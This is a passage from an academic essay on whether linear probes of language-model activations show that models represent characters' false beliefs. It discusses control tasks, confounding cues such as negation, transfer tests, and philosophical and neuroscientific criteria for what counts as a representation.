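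Hewitt and Liang's control avoids the problem by attaching the random labels to words, which recur. They contrast this with random labels for individual examples, which other researchers had used to test whether neural networks can memorise noise. That experiment is informative if one measures accuracy on the training data, but not on held-out data. A control that can only score 50% also makes selectivity redundant, since subtracting 50 from every accuracy leaves the layers and models in the same order.

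The permutation is still useful because it rules out some mistakes, such as accidentally scoring the probe on its training data, or using a data set with so many "true" labels that a constant answer beats 50%. But it is not a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, which requires the random labels to follow a rule that a probe could learn. The two are easy to confuse. Even Barez and colleagues' survey describes a control task simply as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without mentioning that requirement.

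### Probing fewer dimensions

The other control in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* is better. Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and kept only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. Probes on the reduced activations generally retained most of their accuracy on the protagonist label.

With 100 components, a probe has the same number of weights for every model, so a larger model can't gain an advantage from its longer vectors. A probe with so few weights also has much less capacity to memorise its training stories. The procedure for finding the components doesn't use the labels, so it can't leak the answers into them.

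Bortoletto and colleagues also suggest that representations of belief lie in a low-dimensional subspace. To support this, they would need to compare that subspace with others of the same dimension. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) scores each deletion of directions from a model against random subspaces of matched dimension. The same comparison could be used for decoding. If a probe did as well with 100 random directions as with the top 100 components, the information would be spread widely through the activations, and the probe's success with the top components would not show where it lies.

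A small probe can also succeed when the model has done nothing sophisticated. In an example from Jiang, the probe predicts how deeply nested a position is in a sequence of brackets. The depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any activations that contain the two counts. In a small Transformer, it did so perfectly from the first layer. Jiang therefore used a second task, in which the probe had to recover which brackets were still open at positions where the count didn't help.

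### Controls that could have failed

Belief researchers could find a control with a proper rule in Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters write out their reasoning on 25 kinds of task. They then copied activations from single points in the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activations.

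Mehrafarin and Konstas saw a possible shortcut. Activations from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. They built two controls around it:

- In the origin control, every position gets one random label, which stays the same across all questions. A probe can learn it only by recovering the position.
- In the within-position control, they shuffle the real labels among activations from the same position. The success rate at each position stays as it was, and everything else that could predict the outcome disappears.

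They also kept all the activations from one question on the same side of the split. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over the 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

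Both controls scored above chance, so position helps a probe somewhat, but far too little to explain the real scores. The result was weak on one task, causal judgement, where Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below the origin control. If the labels had been permuted across all positions, the controls would have scored 0.5 and would not have shown the effect of position.

A control task for belief should attach random labels to something that recurs across stories, and those labels should be as hard to decode as the real ones. Researchers could write stories using the same 20 characters and 20 objects, each appearing many times, and randomly assign a plus or minus to every character and object. The control label would be "true" if the signs of a story's character and object match, and "false" if they differ. This label has the same logical form as the protagonist label, which also depends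 on how two facts combine. The test stories would pair the same characters and objects in new combinations.

A high score on this control would show that a linear probe can extract arbitrary combinations of facts from the activations. The belief probe's success at combining what Noor saw with what the statement says would then not distinguish that combination from any other. A score near chance would support the belief probe, provided that probes could read each of the two signs separately. Otherwise, the low score might only mean that the activations at the last token no longer identify the character.

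A linear probe can't combine two separately encoded facts, but the network might do so by accident, even without training. Layers with random weights still apply nonlinear functions to mixtures of their inputs, and a probe may find one among thousands of these mixtures that happens to separate the cases. Probing an untrained network would test this. If the probe still reached 78% on the protagonist label, training would have contributed little. The baseline would be at least as useful for the oracle label, which was suspiciously easy to decode even from the smallest Pythia. It would also take little work, because the Pythia checkpoints include the random initial weights.

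Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any context has affected them, offer one more baseline. Pimentel and colleagues use them to define what they call gain, the extra information that a probe gets from activations in context:

gain = H(T | word embeddings) − H(T | activations)

They estimated it for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. BERT's activations gave higher estimates than word embeddings for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The activations gave higher estimates for grammatical relations between words in every language, but by at most 12%.

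For belief, a linear probe on word embeddings is too weak a baseline. Suppose researchers add up the embeddings of all the words in a story and a statement, and train a linear probe on the sum. The probe's score is one number for the story plus another for the statement, so the limit of three pairs in four applies here too, however much the words reveal. The baseline needs a more powerful probe that can combine story and statement itself. If a small network trained on the embeddings of the same few hundred examples also reached 78%, there would be no reason to credit Mistral-7B with working out what Noor believes.

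## What else a belief probe could be reading

Even if a belief probe computes nothing that the model hasn't already computed, it may be reading something other than belief. The probe is trained only to predict the label, and it will use anything in the activations that correlates with the label in the training stories. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to a familiar failure of image classifiers. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand, and may then call a cow on sand a camel.

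### Two facts and a linear rule

In Noor's story, two yes-or-no facts determine both labels. Let s be 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 if she missed it. Let n be 1 if the statement names the new value, almond milk, and 0 if it names the old one. The oracle label is "true" exactly when n is 1, whether or not Noor saw the swap. The protagonist label is "true" exactly when s and n are equal. This pattern is the opposite of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two facts holds. A linear probe that can read either pattern can read the other by reversing the signs of its weights.

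If the activations contain s and n only separately, the equation for the four totals applies, and a linear probe gets at most three of a story's four pairs right. Since the four pairs are equally common, the probe's accuracy is at most 75%.

| Rule | Accuracy on the oracle label | Accuracy on the protagonist label |
|---|---|---|
| "True" if the statement names the new value | 100% | 50% |
| "True" if the character saw the change | 50% | 50% |
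| "True" if both hold | 75% | 75% |
| "True" if both hold or neither does (not linear) | 50% | 100% |

The top row is the reason to discount the oracle results, since one fact about the statement's wording is enough for a perfect score.

On the protagonist label, the best probes on Mistral-7B (up to 78.3%), Llama-2-13B (about 80%) and the fine-tuned Llama-2-70B (a little over 90%) all scored above the 75% ceiling, so these models' activations must combine the two facts in at least some stories. Information about the characters or the setting could not have raised the scores above 75%, because the argument for the ceiling applies to each story separately. Pythia-12B's score of 60% is not evidence that its activations combine the facts.

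Mistral's margin is small, though. Its best probe could have reached its score by getting all four pairs right in only 13% of the stories and three out of four in the rest. But a trained probe would not normally find the three-out-of-four rule, because when the two facts are separate, its loss is lowest if it answers "50%" every time. If we assume 50% accuracy in the remaining stories, the share with all four pairs right rises to 57%. A score above 75% is good evidence that the activations combine the facts, but a score of 65% doesn't rule that out.

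Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. We would expect this if many heads carry the two facts separately, because such a probe can combine them itself.

### Combinations without a purpose

It is tempting to conclude that a model has worked out what Noor believes if a probe on its activations beats the ceiling. But the protagonist label can also be written as

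label = 1 − s − n + 2sn

The product sn is 1 only when Noor saw the swap (s = 1) and the statement names almond milk (n = 1). If the activations contain any separate trace of this product, a linear probe can combine it with s and n to recover the label. The model may have computed that trace for some purpose other than tracking a belief.

Such traces seem to be common. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that models make exclusive-ors linearly readable even when they have no obvious use for them. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on the residual stream could classify the texts almost perfectly by whether they began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. That combination has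 no obvious use for the model. Every other exclusive-or Marks tried was also linearly readable, and Marks conceded the point to Shah.

The replies to the post offer several explanations. One is interference between features. If the same attention heads help write two features, each comes out slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. A commenter named Fabien passed artificial vectors through small random networks, and another commenter took the result to show that exclusive-ors arise naturally in such networks, provided the inputs contain some duplication. Marks had doubted that chance was a sufficient explanation after running the same probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Marks favoured the explanation that a trained model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with the conjunction, and that a probe adds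 them up.

A model can't make combinations of every size linearly readable. According to a proof in the replies, doing so for every exclusive-or of k features takes about 2^(k/2) dimensions, so the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would run out at around 24 features. But pairs take far fewer dimensions, and the protagonist label needs only one pair.

It is unclear how much this weakens the belief results, because models seem to make only some combinations of facts readable by default. If they did so for every pair of facts, probes should be able to read the protagonist label easily almost anywhere in the model, but on most of Mistral-7B's heads they do no better than chance. One commenter tried to replicate Marks's finding on another model by combining "Alice" with the sentiment of a product review. Probes could read each feature separately with over 90% accuracy, but the combination with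 at most 75%. The 78% result alone doesn't show whether "Noor saw it" and "the statement says almond" are a pair that models combine by default.

Marks also found that the pointless combination accounted for little of the variation in the activations. When directions were ranked by how much the activations varied along them, the direction for "not" came first and the direction for "Alice" third, while the combination appeared only from the sixth onwards. A protagonist label that accounted for more of the variation than such by-products would be better evidence that the model computes it for a reason.

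### Cues in the stories

Both facts also correlate with features of the wording. In Noor's story, "oat milk" occurs three times before the statement and "almond milk" once. The plot also puts the old value first and the new value last. A probe could decode the oracle label from a head that tracked which phrase was rarer, or which came last, even if the head did not track what is in the pitcher.

The two versions of the story differ only in their last sentence, where Noor either "sees" or "does not see" her coworker swapping the milk. The protagonist label is therefore determined by whether "not" appears and which value the statement names. One of the replies to Marks singled out combinations with "not" as useful for a model to compute, since "not" reverses what a sentence says. If a model computes such combinations in general, the protagonist label could become readable as a side effect.

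In some stories, an even simpler cue could give the right label. Isabela, a baker, takes a bag from her pantry without realising that an assistant has replaced the sugar with flour, and the story ends "Isabela does not notice the flour." The statement that the bag contains flour then repeats a word from a negated sentence. A head that detects this clash would mark the statement false, which is the correct protagonist label. The same cue would give the wrong label in the story of Ravi, who "does not see the monkey eating the ripe mangoes" and so still believes there are ripe mangoes. A cue that works in many stories but fails in others would produce middling accuracy, much like that of the probes.

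Zhu and colleagues checked which words matter most to their four-way probes by calculating how much a small change to each word's vector would move the activations along a probe's direction. The most important words were those describing the character's desire and first action, the change, and whether the character noticed it. This makes it unlikely that the probes rely on something irrelevant to the plot, but they could still be reading the cues, which are in these same words.

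Other benchmarks avoid "not" but have their own regularities. In the ToMi story about the belt, Evelyn's belief is out of date because "exited" comes before "moved". *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the verbs in some benchmarks, and their meanings, specify a procedure for computing each change of state. When the models received a reliable record of those states, they had much less difficulty with belief questions than earlier end-to-end scores had suggested. A probe on such stories could be reading the model's own record of who was in which room.

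The verb in the question can also matter. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that both people and language models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when a sentence describes where he "thinks" the book is than when it describes where he looks for it. The size of the effect in people was within the range found in the models, so the statistics of language could in principle explain it. If a belief probe picked up the same bias from "Noor believes", it would score better on the stories where Noor misses the change and worse on the others.

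Finally, a probe at the end of a prompt might be reading the answer the model is about to give. This is a serious worry when the prompt ends in a question, but less of one for Mistral-7B, whose prompt contained no question. Also, a probe that only read the coming answer could not have done so much better on the false-belief stories than the model itself did.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes have read a correlate of their label in practice. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA-30B to tell true statements from false ones, using statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Probes on three late layers did well on a topic they had not seen in training, which suggested that they were reading truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann then added a negation, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

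| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on the other topics | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| All affirmative statements, plus negations from the other of these two topics | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

On negated facts, the first set of probes did worse than chance. Even the second set, trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of other negations, did only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but stops doing so on statements only slightly different from it.

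An argument in Marks's post suggests how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product tp then records whether the statement would be true with its "not" deleted. Suppose that the activations vary with t by an amount g along one direction, and with tp by an amount h along another. In affirmative statements t and tp are identical, so a probe trained only on those has no reason to prefer either and uses both in proportion to their size. Its total on a new statement is

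z = t(g² + p·h²)

For a negated statement this becomes t(g² − h²). The probe is right if g is larger than h, at chance if they are equal, and systematically wrong if h is larger. A probe that ignored "not" entirely would have scored 17% to 19% on the negated facts, so scores around 40% suggest a mixture. (The formula is for linear probes and applies only loosely to Levinstein and Herrmann's networks.)

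Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without labels. Training pushes the probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far from 50%. A probe can meet both requirements by tracking truth, but also by tracking whether the statement contains "not". On the last layer, their probes had learned to detect negation. They gave affirmative statements an average probability of 97% and negated ones 4%, and classified 55% of statements correctly.

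Later work has found partial remedies. *Truth is Universal* starts from the negation failure and proposes a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the two components with a design that crosses truth with negation. It takes the difference between average activations for true and false statements, once for affirmative statements and once for negated ones. Adding the two differences gives a general truth direction, which corresponds to t, and subtracting one from the other gives a direction that corresponds to tp. Noor's story has the same layout, with the oracle label corresponding to t and the protagonist label to tp.

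*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and proposes that whether a probe generalises to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. However, its criterion for success is lenient, because a probe only has to rank true negated statements above false ones more often than chance.

More varied training data also helps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, while training on more than 40 data sets improved generalisation. It also cites evidence that a premise placed before a statement can change a truth probe's output. This matters for belief research, where a whole story comes before the statement. Lie detectors still have trouble generalising. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes probes that detected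 lies when a prompt had told the model to lie, but did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a supposed truth probe might have found some other property instead, such as "Sentence is believed by person X". A belief probe might make the opposite mistake and track what is true in the story, since that matches the protagonist label whenever the character sees the change. False-belief stories remove this confusion, but the probe could still be reading the word "not", the order of mention or the choice of verb.

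### Stories that separate the cues

Researchers can write stories in which the cues don't match the belief. Trott and colleagues used 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object in one location and another character moves it to a second. They wrote 16 versions of each, crossing four factors: whether the first character is present for the move, which location the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence says what the first character believes or where they look. Every passage mentions each location twice, so counting mentions doesn't reveal the belief.

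With the cues balanced, only 14 of the 41 models tested responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. These scores come from the models' completions, so they aren't direct evidence about probes. But a model could not have reached the higher scores by following the order or number of mentions, so a probe that did well on these passages would be stronger evidence that a model represents beliefs than one that did well on BigToM.

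Steele and colleagues designed their stories to guard against two shortcuts, recency and copying. In one type of story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben." The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. To check for recency, they varied at random whether the painter Carol sees acts first or last, and reported accuracy for each order. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right colour 87% of the time, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter Carol sees acted last, so much of its success came from repeating the latest colour. Three 7-billion-parameter models solved the task in either order.

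Each story mentions two colours, so a model can't get the answer just by copying the only colour in the text. Steele and colleagues showed how much this matters with a harder task about what one character thinks another believes. A 3-billion-parameter model got 94% right when the text mentioned only one colour. With two colours it got 28% right, well below the 50% expected from picking one at random, because it tended to answer with the true colour.

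Their stories still allow a simpler strategy. In the published example, the name right after "sees" belongs to the painter whose colour is correct. A model could find that name, look up the colour that goes with it, and answer correctly without representing anything as Carol's belief. This rule works whatever the order of events, even with a second colour in the story. The rule is more sophisticated than copying, and some would say it already partly tracks what Carol knows.

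### Transfer tests for belief probes

The most direct way to find out which cue a probe uses is to train it on ordinary stories and test it, without retraining, on stories where the cue points the other way. A probe on Mistral-7B's best head, with 78% accuracy on the protagonist label, would make these predictions:

| Change to the test stories | If the probe reads the belief | If it reads the cue |
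|---|---|---|
| Noor "misses" or "doesn't miss" the swap | Accuracy stays near 78% | "Not" now means that she saw it, so accuracy falls to about 22% |
| Noor doesn't see the swap, but her coworker tells her about it | "Almond milk" becomes true for Noor | "Almond milk" stays false |
| The text mentions the almond milk first and the original oat milk last | Accuracy stays near 78% | A probe that relies on the latest value falls to about 22% |
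| The statement reads "The pitcher does not contain oat milk" | Same verdict as for "contains almond milk" | Same verdict as for "contains oat milk" |
| One character sees the swap and another doesn't, and the statement says whose belief it is about | The verdict changes with the name | The verdict is the same for both names |

The last test is especially useful because the story stays the same word for word, so its wording can't reveal the label until the statement names a character.

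The first test could be run on an existing benchmark, ToMi, whose stories convey who missed the change without using "not". Applying BigToM's probes to these stories unchanged would show how much the probes depend on that word. Zhu and colleagues trained new probes on ToMi instead. The similar results on the two benchmarks are encouraging, but the new probes could rely on different cues. They did reuse BigToM's directions to steer the model's answers on ToMi, but this tests whether the directions influence the output, not what the probes read.

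Failure on a transfer test is harder to interpret than success. As the formula for negated statements shows, a probe can mix the right direction with a wrong one that happened to give the same answers in training, and then fail even though the activations contain what it was supposed to find. After a failure, researchers should therefore train a new probe on stories that vary the cue that misled the first one, and test it on a cue they have not varied before. Levinstein and Herrmann did something similar when they added negated statements about companies to the training data and tested on negated facts.

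None of these tests rules out the possibility that the model combines "not" with whatever else is in the text. To check this, researchers could replace the sentence about seeing the swap with "Noor likes jazz" or "Noor does not like jazz", and label a statement "true" when Noor likes jazz and the statement names almond milk, or when neither is the case. This label has the same exclusive-or structure and grammar as the protagonist label but is unrelated to what anyone believes about the pitcher. If newly trained probes decode both labels equally well, then 78% is the accuracy probes can get from Mistral-7B's activations for any such pair of facts. If accuracy on the new label is at most 75% while accuracy on the protagonist label stays above 75%, the model treats seeing the swap differently from liking jazz.

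## What makes a state a representation and not just a correlate

Suppose a belief probe did well on every set of stories designed to mislead it, so that only Noor's belief could explain its score. The model's activations would then vary with what Noor believes. Representing her belief requires more than that, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

### Tree rings and fuel gauges

A tree's rings carry information about its age. A forester can count them to find the age, but no part of the tree uses them or grows differently because of what they indicate. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, give the rings as an example of representation in a weak sense, where one thing reliably varies with another. In the strong sense, what a state is about helps to explain what the system does.

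A state that represents in the strong sense can also be wrong. Gessell and colleagues take this point from the philosophers Paul Grice and Fred Dretske. The spots on Tommy's face mean measles only if Tommy has measles. If he doesn't, they never meant measles. But a fuel gauge can be wrong, because sediment in an empty tank can make the needle indicate fuel. Tree rings are like the spots. If a drought leaves no ring for one year, the forester gets the tree's age wrong, but the rings don't misrepresent it.

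Information alone also comes too cheaply. If it were enough, then by Pimentel and colleagues' argument even an untrained network would represent Noor's belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses informational theories of representation, on which a successful probe is already relevant evidence. Dretske's version, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) summarise it in *Decoding the Brain*, also requires the information to be in a format that lets the state function as a carrier of it. A linear probe's success bears on the format too, because it shows that a very simple decoder could extract the belief, but it doesn't show that the model contains such a decoder.

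### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical requirements into tests that researchers can run with probes. Harding divides a model at a chosen layer into an upstream part, which turns the text into activations, and a downstream part, which turns the activations into an output. There are three criteria for the activations to represent a property of the text:

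| Criterion | What it requires | What it would demand of a probe for Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | The probe predicts the protagonist label on new stories |
| Use | The model uses this information to perform its task | Without the information, the model gets worse at questions about what Noor believes |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong | A wrong value makes the model answer as if Noor believed something she doesn't |

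A state passes the test for information if some probe can use it to predict the property on held-out examples with a loss below a chosen threshold. This test is easy to pass because it doesn't limit how powerful the probe can be.

Harding puts those limits into the test for use. Ideally, researchers would remove the information in the form in which the downstream layers read it, but they don't know which form that is. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the downstream layers. An intervention a on the activations h has to make every plausible probe g less certain of its verdict:

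H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the uncertainty of the probe's output. It is 0.47 bits when the probe gives "true" a probability of 90%, and it peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50%. A plausible probe has to be successful, linear and no larger than necessary, though Harding offers the last two constraints as provisional. If the intervention changes nothing else and the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information.

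It is hard to remove one piece of information from a model's activations without changing anything else. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, BERT should give the two verbs about the same probability. But the same activations may also carry information about the sentence's grammatical structure. If the intervention damages both, researchers can't tell which loss changed BERT's predictions.

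The same problem can arise with Noor's story. If an intervention meant to remove information about her belief also removed information about whether she saw the swap, the model's answers about her could get worse even if it had never used the belief information. After a clean intervention, the model could still say whether Noor saw the swap and what the pitcher contains, but not what she thinks it contains.

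The third criterion reflects the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that misrepresentation explains failure. For Harding, an activation vector is incorrect if it leads the downstream layers to treat the text as having a property it lacks. Harding's tests change which property the downstream layers extract from the activations. In Noor's case, researchers could switch the attributed belief from oat milk to almond milk and see whether the model answers "almond milk". They could also take a story that the model gets wrong and see whether inserting the correct belief corrects the answer.

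### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

According to Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models*, four conditions are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes no position on whether each condition is necessary. The conditions do not mention misrepresentation.

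A map of Toronto illustrates them. It carries information about the streets, and a driver can navigate by it. Someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk would not be using that information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does has to do with ink. Similarly, leftover information about Noor's belief would not count as a representation of it if that information played no part in anything the model does concerning her.

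Yetman gives two main reasons for dropping misrepresentation, both against the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. First, an accurate representation can lead to failure, since a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Second, a map that shows only the highways correctly still works well for driving on them, so success doesn't require an accurate representation. A representation's effect on a system depends on the procedure that uses it.

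Yetman's examples are convincing about success and failure, but they don't describe a representation that is incapable of error. One map gets the side streets wrong, and Harding requires only that error be possible in principle, which is true of both maps. Yetman also mentions knowledge, a representational state that cannot be false, but the state a person is in when she knows something could usually have been a false belief if the world had been different. The criterion seems worth keeping for attributed beliefs, because a model can misjudge what Noor thinks. A state that always matched the story, however badly the model had misjudged her, would be more like a correlate, such as the rings of a tree.

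A second disagreement, over whether representation is relative to a task, has more practical consequences. Under Harding's criteria it is, so activations might represent Noor's belief for one kind of question and not for another. Yetman objects that this gives up much of what makes representations explanatory. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A representation of Noor's belief should likewise help the model say what she thinks is in the pitcher, whom she would serve from it and why the taste surprises her. Zhu and colleagues partly tested for this, since their tests covered predicted actions as well as beliefs.

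### From the model's own beliefs to Noor's

Neither account covers what makes a representation one of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for this, but they wrote them for a model's own beliefs, which they look for in an internal representation that marks claims as true. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and each condition needs some adjustment to apply to beliefs the model attributes to someone else.

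| Condition | The model's own beliefs | A belief it attributes to Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The sentences marked as true are mostly true, on topics where the model should know | The sentences marked as Noor's beliefs are mostly ones she holds, true or not |
| Coherence | The verdicts are consistent and survive rephrasing | The verdicts are consistent from her point of view and allow her to have no opinion |
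| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for cities, numbers and plants | One way of decoding works for different characters, objects and ways of finding something out |
| Use | The model's output depends on the mark as it would on a belief | Answers about what Noor will say or do depend on it, and answers about the pitcher do not |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy partly because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. This reason does not apply well to Mistral-7B, which got most false-belief questions wrong, so there was little success for accurate attributions to explain. The reason applies much better to newer models that pass false-belief tests.

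Coherence changes the most. A model that is 90% confident that the pitcher contains oat milk should be 10% confident that it doesn't. But if B(p) is the probability that Noor believes p, the rule is weaker:

B(p) + B(not p) ≤ 1

The sum can be close to zero, because Noor may never have considered whether her coworker owns a bicycle and so probably has no belief about it. The protagonist label has only two values, so a probe trained on it cannot indicate that she has no belief. Gessell and colleagues describe the same weakness in classifiers of brain activity. A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs must classify a teddy bear as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence.

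Rephrasing is also a riskier test when the belief is one attributed to someone, because two descriptions of the same thing can require different results. Herrmann and Levinstein reasonably expect a probe to give the same result for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". But Lois Lane thinks that Superman is brave and that Clark Kent is a coward, although they are the same man. A probe for her beliefs that gave the same result for "Superman is brave" and "Clark Kent is brave" would be tracking the facts about him rather than her view of him.

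Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs also have to be stable over time. Some such condition seems essential for attributed beliefs, because false-belief stories depend on it. The belief the model attributes to Noor should stay the same when she doesn't see the swap, and should change if her coworker tells her about it. Researchers could check this by applying the same probe after each sentence of the story.

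Uniformity is a practical requirement, because someone who has found a uniform representation on familiar topics can use it to read beliefs on new ones. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail this requirement, since anyone using it would have to know the topic first. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes conflicting results for truth, with some directions generalising well across topics and even to strategic deception, and others not.

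The condition on use is in one respect easier to test for beliefs a model attributes to others than for its own. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, so that the model might then recommend a newspaper for the rain. They admit that such tests are difficult in general, because a belief affects behaviour only together with other things, and an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently. With a false-belief story, researchers can predict more clearly which answers should change. If they change the belief the model attributes to Noor, its answer about where she will look or what she will pour should change, but its answer about what is really there should not.

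Given their conditions, a separate requirement that a state be able to misrepresent is redundant. A state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly, and so can a state that marks sentences as believed by Noor.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on language models that generate text from left to right. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In large models, accuracy was high, and steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which they count as use. They measured coherence with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by applying probes to other data sets. Coherence was only moderate. The directions were consistent across topics when the training data were diverse. The results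 were especially encouraging for single heads. They conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some theories, such as minimal functionalism.

This is the most complete test of the conditions so far, and it weakens the argument that they are too demanding for any language model to meet. But Mendozza and Søgaard tested sensitivity to truth, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether a model represents Noor's belief. A model could represent what is true very well without separately representing what anyone else thinks.

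### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists debated this inference well before anyone probed a language model for beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that linear probes are heavily inspired by neuroscientists' methods. In multivariate pattern analysis, for example, researchers might scan people's brains while showing them stripes in two orientations, then train a classifier to predict the orientation from the pattern of activity.

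Ritchie and colleagues use the name "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They trace it to the idea that linear classifiers resemble how neurons process one another's signals. If a linear classifier can extract the information, supposedly the brain can too.

They argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier is using. For example, orientation is easy to decode from the primary visual cortex, which certainly represents it. But the blocks of tissue that a scanner measures are too coarse for the classifier to read the columns of neurons that encode orientation directly. It may be using uneven sampling of those columns, biases in how the area maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. Researchers can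 therefore be right about what an area represents even when the classifier relied on other information.

Choosing the most decodable area doesn't help to distinguish a representation from a correlate. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but with 65% accuracy from an area that specialises in motion. Choosing the area with the higher score would have meant choosing the wrong one. Searching for the best of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads relies on similar reasoning.

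A classifier can also succeed when the brain uses a different code from the one being decoded. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. Likewise, a model might store the pair "Noor, oat milk" without having a mark for "true according to Noor". A probe could still predict the protagonist label if the model compared the stored pair with the statement.

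Researchers who use decoding have partly accepted the point about function. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) tie the claim that a pattern of activity represents something to the function it serves. Others still infer representation directly from decoding. *Canonical template tracking*, a 2023 paper on measuring neural representations, treats above-chance decoding as informative about what the brain represents. Favela and Machery write in *Reply to Inês Hipólito* that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain about which brain activity counts as representation.

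Language models avoid some of these problems. A scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons in each block, whereas a probe receives the exact numbers that the next layer receives. In a language model, a linear probe also more closely resembles the system's own reader, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. If a linear probe can extract Noor's belief at some layer, the next layer could extract it too, but this doesn't show that it does. Linear classifiers are also just as "greedy", as Ritchie and colleagues put it, when applied to language models. For example, Marks's probes read a pointless combination of "Alice" and "not" from exact activations.

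Ritchie and colleagues propose connecting the structure of the activity to behaviour. In some experiments, the further a brain pattern lay from a classifier's boundary, the faster people categorised what they saw, as a standard psychological model predicts. The equivalent test for Noor would be whether the probe's total z predicts how strongly the model prefers "oat milk" when someone asks what she thinks. Friedman and Duede (2026) similarly argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that match internal states to beliefs are too fragile on their own.

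### When the model is wrong and the probe is right

The model's errors are the best behaviour for distinguishing the accounts. When the character missed the change, Mistral-7B answered correctly in 33% of cases and the best probe was right in 76%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the model must have systematically preferred the answer that matched the facts.

Zhu and colleagues used different stories to measure the probe's accuracy (76%) and the model's (33%). Assuming the two sets were similarly difficult, even if the probe was right in every story that the model answered correctly, it must also have been right in another 76 − 33 = 43% of all the stories. That is nearly two thirds of the 67% that the model got wrong.

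It is tempting to say that the model knew what Noor believed and failed to say so. At least three explanations are possible:

| Explanation | What the probe reads when the model is wrong | What happens if researchers change the activations |
|---|---|---|
| The model attributes the right belief but answers from the facts | The right belief | Strengthening the attribution can correct the answer |
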